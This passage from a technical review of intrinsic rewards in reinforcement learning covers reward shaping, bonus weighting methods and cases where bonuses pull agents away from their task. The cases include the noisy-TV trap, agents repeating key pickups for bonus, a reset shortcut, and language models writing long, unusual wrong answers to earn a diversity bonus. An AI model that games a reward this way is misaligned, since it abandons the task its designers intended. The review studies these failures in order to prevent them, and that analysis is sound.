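- All actions that are optimal for the task have the same combined value, counting both task reward and bonus.
- Every other action has a lower combined value.

Potential-based shaping meets these conditions by making the total bonus independent of the action. A bonus whose total depends on the action can also meet them, as long as it never makes a worse action as good as the best. Doubling the task reward, for example, keeps the optimal policies of any task, yet Forbes and colleagues prove that it is not potential-based in any environment where the agent's actions matter. This is consistent with the converse of the 1999 theorem, which applies to a fixed F that has to suit every task, whereas doubling the reward gives a different F in each task.

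ADOPS also fits the added reward to the task. It uses four quantities, all under the current policy. V_E and V_I are the task reward and the bonus that the agent expects from the current state, Q_E is the task reward it expects if it takes a given action first, and V_I(s′) is the bonus it expects from the next state. With F as the original bonus, the action's combined value falls short of the state's by

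Ω = V_E + V_I − Q_E − F − γV_I(s′)

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω).

Suppose the current policy has an expected return of 10 from the task and 2 from bonuses, for a total of 12. An action worth 8 from the task and 5 from bonuses totals 13, so ADOPS cuts its bonus by slightly more than 1 to bring the total below 12. If the action were worth only 3.5 in bonuses, it would total 11.5 and ADOPS would leave it alone. Another action, worth 11 from the task and 0.5 from bonuses, also totals 11.5, but it is better for the task than the current policy, so ADOPS raises its bonus by 0.5.

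Forbes and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same when the rule uses the values of an optimal policy. An agent with those values would already know the best actions, so this version is mainly of theoretical interest. For the practical version, they also assume that training ends only at stable policies, roughly those that can't be improved by changing one action in one state. The assumption matters because ADOPS may raise a better action's bonus only enough to create a tie, as in the example. A policy that never takes that action then gains nothing by switching to it.

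ADOPS can steer the agent away from the best policy even when the values of the current policy are exactly right. In the two-state task with full observation, the best policy is to go right and stay there. Suppose the agent starts on the left and always goes left. Under this policy, staying on the left is worth −5, and going right and then coming back is worth −6.8. A novelty bonus of 3 for the trip would raise its value to −3.8 and get the agent to try it. But ADOPS classes the trip as worse for the task and cuts the bonus to just under 1.8, so staying on the left looks better again.

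"Always left" is not a stable policy, because staying on the right would be better than coming back. The proof therefore assumes that training does not end with this policy. But a learner that never visits the right-hand side has no data showing that staying there is better, and ADOPS cut the bonus that gave it an incentive to go. If ADOPS had used the values of an optimal policy, it would not have cut the bonus.

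Errors in the estimates cause further problems. ADOPS does not cap the bonus for a poor action that the learner overrates, and it may cut the bonus for the best action if the learner underrates it. Forbes and colleagues offer only a brief argument that bounded errors in the estimates lead to bounded errors in the learned values, and they do not derive how much task return an agent could lose. So ADOPS avoids the choice between preserving the optimal policies and smoothing the reward only to the extent that the learner already has good estimates of the task's values, which it lacks early in a sparse task.

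They therefore also tested ADOPES, which starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction during training. They compared these methods with the plain bonus, GRM, and PIES, which fades the bonus to zero, in Montezuma's Revenge with random network distillation as the bonus. They ran the plain bonus, PIES and each version of ADOPS 20 times, and each version of GRM 10 times.

- Both versions of GRM scored significantly lower than the plain bonus (p = 0.009 and 0.031).
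- PIES also scored lower, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).
- All three versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES.
- Only ADOPES at full bonus weight scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038).

This is fairly good evidence that ADOPS works better than repayment in long runs. The evidence that it improves on a plain bonus is weaker, since a p-value of 0.038 is not very convincing when it is the best of three comparisons. The plain bonus also had the default weight of 1, and a version of ADOPES with half that weight learned faster than the other runs, so a better-tuned plain bonus might have closed the gap. A higher score also doesn't show that the optimum stayed the same, and no experiment in a game of this size can check that directly.

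### Potentials over what the agent has learned

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) applies the theorem to the whole process of learning. It uses a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent does not know which environment it is in but has a prior probability for each possibility. The state combines the agent's physical situation with everything it has observed so far. A learning algorithm is then a policy, because it determines what to do after each possible history.

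They extend the same cancellation argument to prove that adding γΦ(next) − Φ(current) preserves optimal learning behaviour when Φ is a function of these larger states. They also show that other bonuses can worsen the behaviour of even an optimal learner.

This covers novelty if, for example, Φ is the number of rooms the agent has discovered. With γ = 0.99, finding a sixth room adds 0.99 × 6 − 5 = 0.94 to the reward. Every step without a discovery subtracts 0.01 for each room already found, or 0.05 with five rooms. If the agent starts with no rooms discovered, the discounted shaping rewards over its lifetime add up to zero.

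The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, not each run separately. Within a single run, finding more rooms can raise the total, so a learner that optimises one run at a time optimises an altered objective. Once it has found every room, the bonus subtracts the same amount at each step and no longer affects how the learner ranks policies for runs of equal length. A potential of this kind can therefore change the objective during exploration without changing the final task optimum.

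An optimal learner gains nothing from such a bonus, because it already values information correctly. Lidayan and colleagues see bonuses as corrections for practical algorithms, which misjudge the value of gathering information or of being in a particular state. The guarantee does not mean that a given potential will correct those errors. For example, a potential that counts the rooms found helps if finding rooms is useful, but in another task it may mislead a practical learner for a long time.

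### Guarantees for particular tasks

A bonus can also keep the optimum because of how the task works. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that a bonus is redundant if the intrinsic and task returns rank policies the same way. Their example is repeating ten symbols in reverse order. The symbols appear on a fixed schedule, the agent sees the same view at every step of the answer phase, and the first wrong answer ends the run.

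The agent can therefore make the run longer only by answering correctly. E3B gives a bonus at every step, so an agent with perfect recall collects as much of it as any agent can. That agent also has the highest task return, so it is optimal for the sum of the two rewards. The two rewards may still rank some imperfect policies differently, because getting only the last symbol wrong ends the run no sooner than a perfect answer. NovelD's average bonus was numerically zero in this task, so it did not change the ranking of policies.

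Keeping the bonus small gives a weaker guarantee that holds in any task. If the bonus is always between 0 and b per step, its discounted total is between 0 and b / (1 − γ). The best policy under the combined reward then has a task return within b / (1 − γ) of the optimum, because the bonus cannot make up for a larger loss. Such a bonus is ε-coherent with ε = b / (1 − γ), and unlike potential-based shaping, it may still remove local optima.

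Malegaonkar and colleagues apply this limit to the tiny reward that their invisible-path task gives for re-entering familiar tiles. The reward is 0.1/128 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.995 the total can never exceed 0.156, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. They conclude that the optimal policy is unchanged. The comparison rules out collecting the tiny reward forever instead of going to a goal the agent can reliably reach. It does not by itself rule out a short detour on the way, but next to the goal each step of delay loses 0.005 and gains less than 0.001, so a detour there also lowers the return. The low success rates under this reward therefore almost certainly arose because the agent failed to learn the optimal policy, not because that policy had changed.

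## How do intrinsic rewards pull an agent away from its task?

An agent with an intrinsic reward may neglect its task because some other behaviour earns more under the combined reward, which means the optimum has moved. It may also neglect its task when completing it would still earn the most, because it never finds or keeps the behaviour that completes it. The training curves can look the same either way. We can tell the two cases apart by comparing the combined reward the agent gets from its learned behaviour with what it would get from completing the task. If the learned behaviour earns more, a better learning algorithm will not help.

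### Staying or finishing

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that gives a reward of R and ends the run. It can instead stay away and collect an intrinsic reward of b at every step, with weight λ. Staying forever has a return of λb(1 + γ + γ² + …), so it is better than finishing at once when

λb / (1 − γ) > R

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the best policy changes from finishing immediately to never finishing once the weighted bonus λb exceeds 0.01 per step. The change is abrupt because a single step of delay, which gains λb and loses (1 − γ)R, has the same threshold as never finishing. If runs have a time limit, the best policy above the threshold is to finish at the last moment, so a high success rate does not prove that the optimum is unchanged.

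The threshold is lower when the agent has to leave the bonus to reach the goal. If the goal is 50 steps away with no bonus on the way, it is worth only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 at the start, so a weighted bonus of about 0.006 per step is enough to keep the agent where it is.

A bonus that fades moves the optimum only temporarily. With a count bonus of 1/√N and λ = 0.1, the weighted bonus for staying in one state is above 0.01 until the hundredth visit, after which finishing is better.

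*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a clear case of a bonus above the threshold. In DoorKey, a grid with a key and a locked door, agents earned a fixed bonus every time they triggered certain events, such as picking up the key. In all 20 training runs, the agent learned to repeat these events, with about 297 pick-ups and an intrinsic return of 77 per episode. The task reward is at most 1 and an episode lasts at most 640 steps, so the bonus averaged at least 0.12 per step, twelve times the threshold. A bonus this large moved the optimum from completing the task to repeating the events.

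### Noise that never becomes predictable

Prediction error should fade as the agent's model improves, but part of it may come from randomness that no model can predict. Suppose an agent can flip a fair coin at every step, with the result recorded as 0 or 1. The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. With λ = 0.1, each flip earns a weighted bonus of 0.025, so continuing to flip the coin is better for the agent than finishing the task.

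Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stops to watch static on a television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, soon after he proposed prediction error as a reward.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which an agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a reward of 1. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the goal. With the bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still came to reach the goal consistently after long training. Whether the television also moved the optimum depends on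 how large the weighted prediction error was at each step.

The problem also appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, a game to which no one had added a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the game with a setting that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. One agent earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. It moved back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus. In another game, Venture, the same kind of bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, so the harm depends on whether the agent finds a convenient source of noise. The optimum probably did move in Montezuma's Revenge, since the error at the boundary never fades, but these scores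 don't rule out a failure of learning as well.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues proposed, avoids this trap. The agent's network learns to predict a fixed network's output for the current observation, so the target contains no randomness. The agent scored 8,152 with this bonus.

But randomness in the observations can still keep supplying novelty. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a test in a maze of four rooms, one of which added a random number from 0 to 11 to each observation. Each position in that room could therefore look twelve different ways, so the agent needed about twelve times as many visits to become equally familiar with all of them. The noise reduced the success rate of PPO with random network distillation by about 11 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for SGCRL, a goal-reaching method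 without a novelty bonus. The difference was small even though the agent with the bonus spent two to four times as much of each run in the noisy room as SGCRL did. There are only 371 possible states, so the novelty must eventually run out, and this noise delays the agent without permanently moving the optimum.

Other remedies try to separate noise from what the agent can still learn:

- Some methods predict only features that the agent's actions influence, which removes a television that changes by itself. They fail if the agent has the remote control, as in the 2018 maze.
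- Others estimate how random each transition is and subtract that estimate from the prediction error.
- Methods based on learning progress reward the improvement in the agent's predictions instead of their error. Schmidhuber proposed the first of these in 1991.

Hou, An and Du (2025) return to learning progress in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their reward is the logarithm of the error expected from an earlier version of the model, minus the logarithm of the current model's error. For the coin, both errors are 0.25, so the reward is 0. If the error on another transition falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

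Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing new. In tests with added noise, their method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than earlier methods. Such a reward fades once the model stops improving, so in the long run the learning objective should approach the task return. They still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, because most earlier remedies need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data.

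### Dancing with skulls

Agents trained with random network distillation kept interacting with dangerous objects after they had collected all the points they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them.

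Another design choice may have contributed. Burda and colleagues did not end the intrinsic return at "game over", because an agent that loses all future novelty when it dies may become too cautious. As a result, the agent gives up less intrinsic reward by dying. They still ended the task return at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

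Forbes and colleagues treat both the noisy television and the skulls as signs that the bonus has changed the optimal policy. The evidence for the skulls is weaker. The agents started dancing only after they had run out of points they knew how to get, and then even a tiny bonus determines what the agent does. A policy that went on to new rooms might well have earned more points and a larger novelty bonus, in which case the dance was only a local optimum. The bonus for jumping over the same skull should also shrink with repetition.

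In one part of the same game, the bonus was too small. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, although opening nearer doors gives points immediately. The novelty bonus behind the last doors did not make up for those points, and the agent found the right strategy only rarely, by chance.

Later remedies for both problems include rewarding only surprises that are themselves unfamiliar, adjusting the bonus's weight automatically, and shaping the reward in a way that provably leaves the task's optimum unchanged.

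### Maximum novelty without the useful information

Viteri and colleagues show that even a policy that maximises the bonus can skip the most informative action available, so raising the weight on the bonus may not improve exploration.

The environment is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Playing keeps the display active, and the display responds to the agent's buttons with digits and random colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

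Inspecting is strictly more informative. An agent that inspects can work out what it would have seen while playing, because it knows the display's rule and has heard the same alarm. An agent that plays cannot recover the answer it skipped. However long the silence has lasted, the alarm may still ring later. Nevertheless, several common rewards favour playing:

- A count bonus is higher for labels the agent has seldom seen. With the display dark, almost every observation is the same, and the bonuses over 10,000 steps add up to about 200. An agent that plays can spread its observations over more labels and collect at least 330.
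- A reward for surprise gives 2 bits for the first observation in either mode. After that, the random colours add 1 bit each time the display changes, and the dark display adds nothing.
- Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the agent can choose the next digit, and 0 when the display is dark.

With a surprise or empowerment reward, every optimal policy skips the inspection at any discount factor below 1. Every optimal policy also skips it with the count bonus, over any fixed horizon of 64 steps or more.

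When the reward is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about which possible world is real, the best policy does inspect if there is any discounting. Without discounting, all policies tie at 2 bits, because a long silence eventually makes a future alarm very improbable.

Rewarding changes in belief can also lead an agent to learn less when it can learn in stages. Suppose an agent can either learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the agent receives 1.875 for learning all four and 3 for learning only three. If the reward is information gain, it receives 4 bits and 3 bits, so learning all four gives the higher reward.

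These results concern exact optima and the evidence a policy gathers in one run, without training. A learning algorithm may have gathered extra evidence over many earlier runs. The results also involve no task reward, but we can add one. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly stating, right after the start, whether the alarm will ever ring. Inspecting raises its expected task reward from 0.5 to 1. With γ = 0.99, playing yields about 50 more bits of surprise than inspecting, so if the bonus has a weight above roughly 0.01, the better policy is to play and guess the answer. The optimum moves because the bonus favors surprise over the information the task requires.

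### A capped reward with a shortcut

If lasting bonuses are the problem, limiting how much intrinsic reward an agent can collect might help. Metoyer tested a capped reward modelled on bodily needs such as hunger. The agent has three needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each starts at 0.5, grows slowly, and falls when the agent does the matching activity. The reward at each step is the decrease in D, the sum of the squared needs.

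The rewards over a run add up to D at the start minus D at the end. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot be negative, so the agent cannot collect more than 0.75 in total, whatever it does. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −D, except that the discount factor is missing and D may not be zero at the end.

Metoyer then gave the agent a shortcut, an action that sets all three needs to zero. The table shows the results in DoorKey when the needs grow by 1/160 per step. A training run counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time near the end of training.

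| Reward and available actions | Training runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| With needs, no reset | 20 |
| With needs, free reset | 1 |
| With needs, reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| With needs, reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| With needs, reset costs 1 | 20 |

Across four versions of this experiment, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

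Agents could earn more by solving DoorKey with a free reset than by abandoning the task. A run that fails the task earns at most 0.75, while on each of 200 sampled layouts Metoyer found a solution that earned at least 1.46. The best of these solutions used the reset once or twice. The trained agents earned only about 0.7. Agents with the same limited view of the grid solved the task when they had no reset, so the limited view does not explain the gap.

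By the end of training, the agents pressed the reset on only 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. In one setting the typical share had been 71 per cent early in training, but by the end the agents' choices were close to random in every setting. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to exploit the shortcut.

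All but one of the 80 agents had also reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that a nearly random agent already collects most of the available relief, and that the frequent rewards from pressing drown out the rare reward at the goal. The shortcut also stops the reward from guiding the agent, because picking up the key relieves almost nothing when the needs are already near zero.

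Even without the shortcut, agents sometimes failed to learn the behavior that their training reward favored. When Metoyer made the needs grow faster, some agents kept picking up and dropping the key to relieve one need, while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. This happened in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, in 9 at 1/40 and in 18 at 1/30. At 1/20, these agents averaged −0.94 on the combined return they were trained to maximize, while the best solution Metoyer found earned at least 0.97 on every layout.

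This habit disappeared when Metoyer stopped PPO from rescaling, within each batch, its estimates of how good each action was. The habit also did not persist in the second task. However, turning off the rescaling did not protect agents from the reset, and agents with only the task reward then failed in all 20 runs.

### A searched reward meets the same shortcut

A reward selected for its results might be sturdier than one designed by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a search for rewards of the same general form, using 1,560 training runs. Each candidate combined needs for four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates on two tasks.

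The reward selected from the evolutionary search also helped on a task that neither search had used. Its success rate averaged 46 per cent over training, compared with 0.4 per cent for the task reward alone and 6 per cent for a novelty bonus. The hand-designed needs did better, at 77 per cent, but on that task the needs for grasping and opening responded only to the key and the locked door.

Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with a free reset. Average success over training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4 out of 20. Agents trained with the task reward alone had averaged 29 per cent in a separate set of runs.

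Here too, the optimal policy almost certainly still completed the task. A failed run can get at most 0.64, the cap on this reward. An agent that presses the reset once and then walks to the goal gets nearly all of that plus the task reward. Metoyer measured the shortest solutions in DoorKey, and even with the longest of these, at 26 steps, the agent's discounted total would be about 1.37.

The agents lost most of their task success even though the reset raised the average intrinsic return only from 0.59 to 0.64. The search could not select against this failure because none of its training environments contained the reset. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the environments used for selection.

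### An easy bonus on hard questions

Language models can collect too much of a bonus in a similar way. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a method called DIVER in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025). The model writes eight answers to each question and gets a reward of 1 for each correct one. It also gets a bonus for answers that differ from the other seven in their wording or formulas.

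Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping and state a theorem that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But the theorem does not cover the reward they use, because their potential is not zero at the end of the run. The sum of the shaping rewards therefore depends on the diversity of the finished answer, so of two correct answers of equal length, the more unusual one earns more.

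A weaker guarantee holds. The diversity measures are at most 1, so if the bonus's weight is below 1 and the other seven answers stay the same, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one. The bonus can still change which correct answer is best.

Hu and colleagues recognise that a guarantee about the optimum is not enough, because on hard questions diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. When they gave the diversity bonus to all answers, test accuracy fell severely and the answers became extremely long, since longer answers earned a larger bonus. A length penalty stopped the answers from growing, but accuracy remained poor.

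The learning algorithm makes this worse. It subtracts the average of the eight answers' rewards from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only through the bonus, so dividing cancels the weight λ. A weight of 0.01 then pushes the model towards unusual wrong answers as strongly as a weight of 1. Gradually lowering the weight, which Hu and colleagues also do, has no effect on such a group until the weight reaches zero.

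Giving the bonus only to correct answers solves this, because eight wrong answers in a group then all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. With this rule, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 per cent for a similar method without the bonus. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, DIVER averaged 58.8 per cent and the other method 55.2 per cent.

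## How should the weight on the intrinsic reward be chosen and changed during training?

No known rule gives the right weight in advance. A designer can keep the weight fixed, fade it to zero, adjust it using training data, or avoid adding the two rewards together. Each strategy is guaranteed to keep the intended optimum only if the designer meets that strategy's requirement.

| Strategy | Requirement | Guarantee |
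|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight λ | One weight that suits the whole of training | Loss of at most λb / (1 − γ), if the bonus is between 0 and b per step |
| Fading to zero | A schedule that matches the learner's progress | The final objective is the task return |
| Constraint on extrinsic return | A good estimate of the best extrinsic return | No loss if the estimate is exact |
| Learned reward | Some task reward in the data | None |
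| Surrogate gradient | A best policy within reach of a few intrinsic updates | No loss at the optimum of the surrogate |
| Gradient projection | A separate gradient for each reward | The bonus does not oppose the task at the current policy |

None of these guarantees ensures that training gets past a local optimum.

### A fixed weight

Any fixed weight up to ε(1 − γ)/b keeps the loss within ε. With γ = 0.99, b = 1 and ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.0005, which may be far too small to remove a local optimum. In practice, designers look for a larger weight by trial and error.

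The right weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 61 Atari games with random network distillation as the bonus and the same weight for every game. Across the games, a run with the bonus had an estimated 0.49 probability of outscoring a run without it, so the bonus gave no consistent advantage.

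They got slightly better results by normalising the task reward. Their code keeps a running discounted sum of task rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum. Dividing by a positive number does not change the task's optimum, though subtracting an average from every reward could change it if the policy affects how long a run lasts. But the divisor changes during training, which changes the bonus's effective weight even when its nominal weight is fixed. If the agent's task rewards double in size, the divisor eventually doubles too, and each point of task reward then counts half as much against the bonus.

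Chen and colleagues tried several weights on each of a smaller set of games, and no single weight worked well in all of them. A weight that made the intrinsic and task rewards about equal in size greatly improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. Researchers regard James Bond as easy to explore, yet a high weight did better there than a low one, so a game's reputation for being easy or hard to explore is a poor guide to choosing the weight.

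Even with a fixed weight and fixed units, the objective changes during training if the bonus depends on past visits. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) note that the agent usually cannot observe the visit counts behind its bonus. They add the counts, or a summary of them, to the agent's observation and report better exploration with several kinds of bonus. Adding the counts or summary makes the combined objective easier to learn, but its optimum can still differ from the task's.

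### Fading the bonus to zero

If the bonus fades to zero, training ends on the task reward alone. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), from *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), applies this idea to advice of any quality. The agent learns action values Q from the unchanged task reward and separate values Φ from the advice, and combines them only to choose actions. In the notation of *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a), where ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training.

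Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES to novelty bonuses by applying the weight to the bonus itself. The weight ζ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount at each update:

ζₙ = max(0, ζₙ₋₁ − 1/C)

The bonus therefore disappears after C updates, and the objective is "policy-invariant" from then on. Whether the learner reaches the intended optimum still depends on where the learner is when the bonus disappears. In the one-parameter example, it had to be on the right side of a trough.

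In the blind two-state task, removing the bonus too early sends the learner back to the trap at θ = 0. The return has a trough at θ = 0.325, and an entropy bonus of weight τ = 0.6 removes the trap. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.001, a learner that starts at θ = 0.05 takes about 200 updates to pass the trough. If the designer removes the bonus after 150 updates, when θ is about 0.23, the learner slides back to 0. The learner continues to 1 if the bonus is kept for 250 updates and then removed.

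During a gradual fade, the weight τ has to stay high enough for the bonus to outweigh any downward slope in the task return at the learner's current position. At θ = 0.2, where the slope is −3, τ must be above 0.43. At θ = 0.3, a weight of 0.14 is enough. The designer would need to know the landscape to work out these values, and a schedule fixed in advance does not adjust if the learner is slower than expected.

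Fading the bonus too late leaves too few updates to correct the bias. By then the policy may rarely take the actions the task requires, so its samples do little to change it. If training stops before the weight reaches zero, the final objective still contains the bonus. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping* criticises fixed schedules because they waste samples on bad advice and can cut good advice short.

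In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues set C to 15,000 updates, so that the bonus disappeared halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. A shift in the optimum probably did not cause the drop, because lowering the weight on a given intrinsic return cannot make the best policy worse at the task. More likely, the agents still needed the bonus to keep reaching distant rewards.

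Forbes and colleagues suggest that the early success occurred because the weight, as it faded to zero, passed through values that worked better than the default of 1.

Chen and colleagues also tested fading the bonus linearly, which did better across the Atari games than the original fixed-weight bonus. But on the games where a bonus helps most, the average normalised score was 384 with fading and 385 without it. Fading seems to help mainly where the bonus has become a distraction.

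### A constraint that adjusts the weight

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the main proposal of Chen and colleagues, replaces the schedule with feedback from training. It starts from a constrained problem:

maximise J(π) + λJᵢₙₜ(π), subject to J(π) = max J

Every policy that satisfies the constraint achieves the maximum extrinsic return, so an exact solution is a task-optimal policy with the highest intrinsic return.

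Since the maximum of J is unknown, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward to stand in for the best one. Call this the task policy π_T and the other the mixed policy π_M. A multiplier α ≥ 0 penalises the mixed policy for earning less task reward than the task policy:

(1 + α)J(π_M) + λJᵢₙₜ(π_M) − αJ(π_T)

Relative to the task reward, the bonus now has a weight of λ/(1 + α). At the starting value of α = 0.5 this is two thirds of λ, and at α = 4 it is a fifth. The weight can never exceed λ, so the designer still has to choose a sensible scale. Training then repeats these steps:

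1. Run the mixed policy, and use its data to improve the task policy.
2. When the objective stops changing in the right direction, run the task policy and use its data to improve the mixed policy.
3. When that stops helping, replace α with α − β[J(π_M) − J(π_T)], where β is a small step size.

EIPO raises α, which weakens the bonus, when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, and lowers α when it earns more. It can lower α only because its task policy is imperfect. In the exact problem, the mixed policy is compared with the best possible extrinsic return, which no policy can exceed, so α could never fall.

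If both of EIPO's policies settle at the same local optimum, their returns match and α stops changing, even though neither policy satisfies the original constraint. EIPO also estimates each policy's return from the other's runs, which works only if the two behave similarly. Forbes and colleagues note that there is no proof that EIPO preserves the optimal policies.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small grid with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. Dots appeared at new random positions in the corridor in every run, so the corridor was a lasting source of novelty. Over five seeds, EIPO did slightly better than agents with only the task reward, and agents with the plain bonus did worst. EIPO's multiplier fell for about 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and began to rise after about a million steps.

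Across the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability (95 per cent interval 0.62 to 0.67) of outscoring training on the task reward alone, and a 0.59 probability of outscoring the linear fade. A method that also kept two similar policies, but without the constraint, did no better than the normalised fixed-weight bonus. This is good evidence that the constraint contributed to the gain.

On the hard exploration games, meaning those where the original bonus beat the task reward alone, EIPO had an average normalised score of 436. The fixed-weight bonus scored 427 with normalised task rewards and 385 without. All three confidence intervals were very wide, from about 100 to at least 750, so these results are not good evidence that EIPO explores better. It is clearer that EIPO limits the harm a bonus does in easier games.

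In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell near the end as the score jumped. A fading schedule would not have allowed that fall. EIPO also outperformed fixed weights tuned separately for each game in the smaller set. Its gains were less consistent when the curiosity bonus changed but the settings for α and β stayed the same. The designer may therefore have to tune those settings for each type of bonus, even if λ does not need to be tuned for each game.

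### Learning the reward itself

A more flexible approach is to learn the whole added reward, not just its weight. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, use a network with parameters η that assigns a reward to each action in each state. They call this reward intrinsic, although it is not independent of the task, because the network learns from the extrinsic return. Each iteration makes two updates, with step sizes a and b:

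θ′ = θ + a∇[J(θ) + λJ_η(θ)]

η′ = η + b∇_η J(θ′)

The first update is an ordinary policy gradient step on the sum of the two returns. The second changes the learned reward so that the same step would have led to a higher extrinsic return. By the chain rule, the gradient for this second update is the gradient of J at θ′ multiplied by the derivative of θ′ with respect to η. The learned reward for an action therefore rises if making that action more likely would improve the task return. To save data, the method reuses the runs collected with θ and reweights them as if they came from θ′.

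This rule does not directly help the agent escape a local optimum. At a smooth peak the slope of J is zero, so the learned reward does not change. Beside the peak, the slope points back towards it, so the updates push the learned reward towards encouraging a return. The update is also zero if the runs contain no task reward. The method therefore seems better suited to tasks with delayed rewards than to tasks with local optima.

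Zheng and colleagues tested a learned reward on five simulated robots that received the accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs each, adding the learned reward improved on PPO for four robots and did worse for the four-legged ant. Training the policy on the learned reward alone worked about as well as training it on the mixture of learned and task rewards for three robots, worse for the hopper and better for the half-cheetah. The learned reward must therefore have contained much of the information in the task reward.

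The learned reward also improved on A2C in all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10 per cent in nine. This evidence is weaker, because the reported results use the best of 24 settings for each game, while A2C kept its default settings. Even if all 24 settings were equally good, the best of the 24 five-run averages would exceed the true average by about 0.9 standard deviations of a single run. The learned reward also beat a constant bonus for staying alive in 13 of the games. Bahrpeyma points out that choosing a reward by its effect on the task return does not prove that the reward is sound.

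### Intrinsic updates without a weighted sum

Cho and Tran's Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization (IRPO) trains copies of a policy on intrinsic rewards and evaluates them on the task. It has no weight λ, so the designer instead chooses the number N and size of the intrinsic updates to each copy.

Let φₖ(θ) be the copy that results from N updates on intrinsic reward k, starting from the base policy θ. With enough emphasis on the best copy, IRPO solves

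max over θ and k of J(φₖ(θ))

Its surrogate gradient for the base policy averages the chain-rule gradients from the copies, giving more weight to copies with a higher extrinsic return.

Suppose the extrinsic return is −x² and the intrinsic return is −(x + 2)². A copy of the base policy is updated five times on the intrinsic return with a step size of 0.05. Each update moves the copy a tenth of the remaining way to −2, so 59 per cent of the distance is left after five. The base policy settles at x = 1.39, because its copy then ends at 0, the task optimum. The copy is the policy to keep at the end of training, since its extrinsic return is 0 and the base policy's is −1.92.

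With a single intrinsic reward and small, exact updates, φ only shifts and stretches the landscape, so every local optimum of J remains a local optimum in the new coordinates. IRPO can still help, because the copies may cross a flat region or a trough before the task gradient is used. It can find the best policy only if N intrinsic updates can reach that policy from some base policy.

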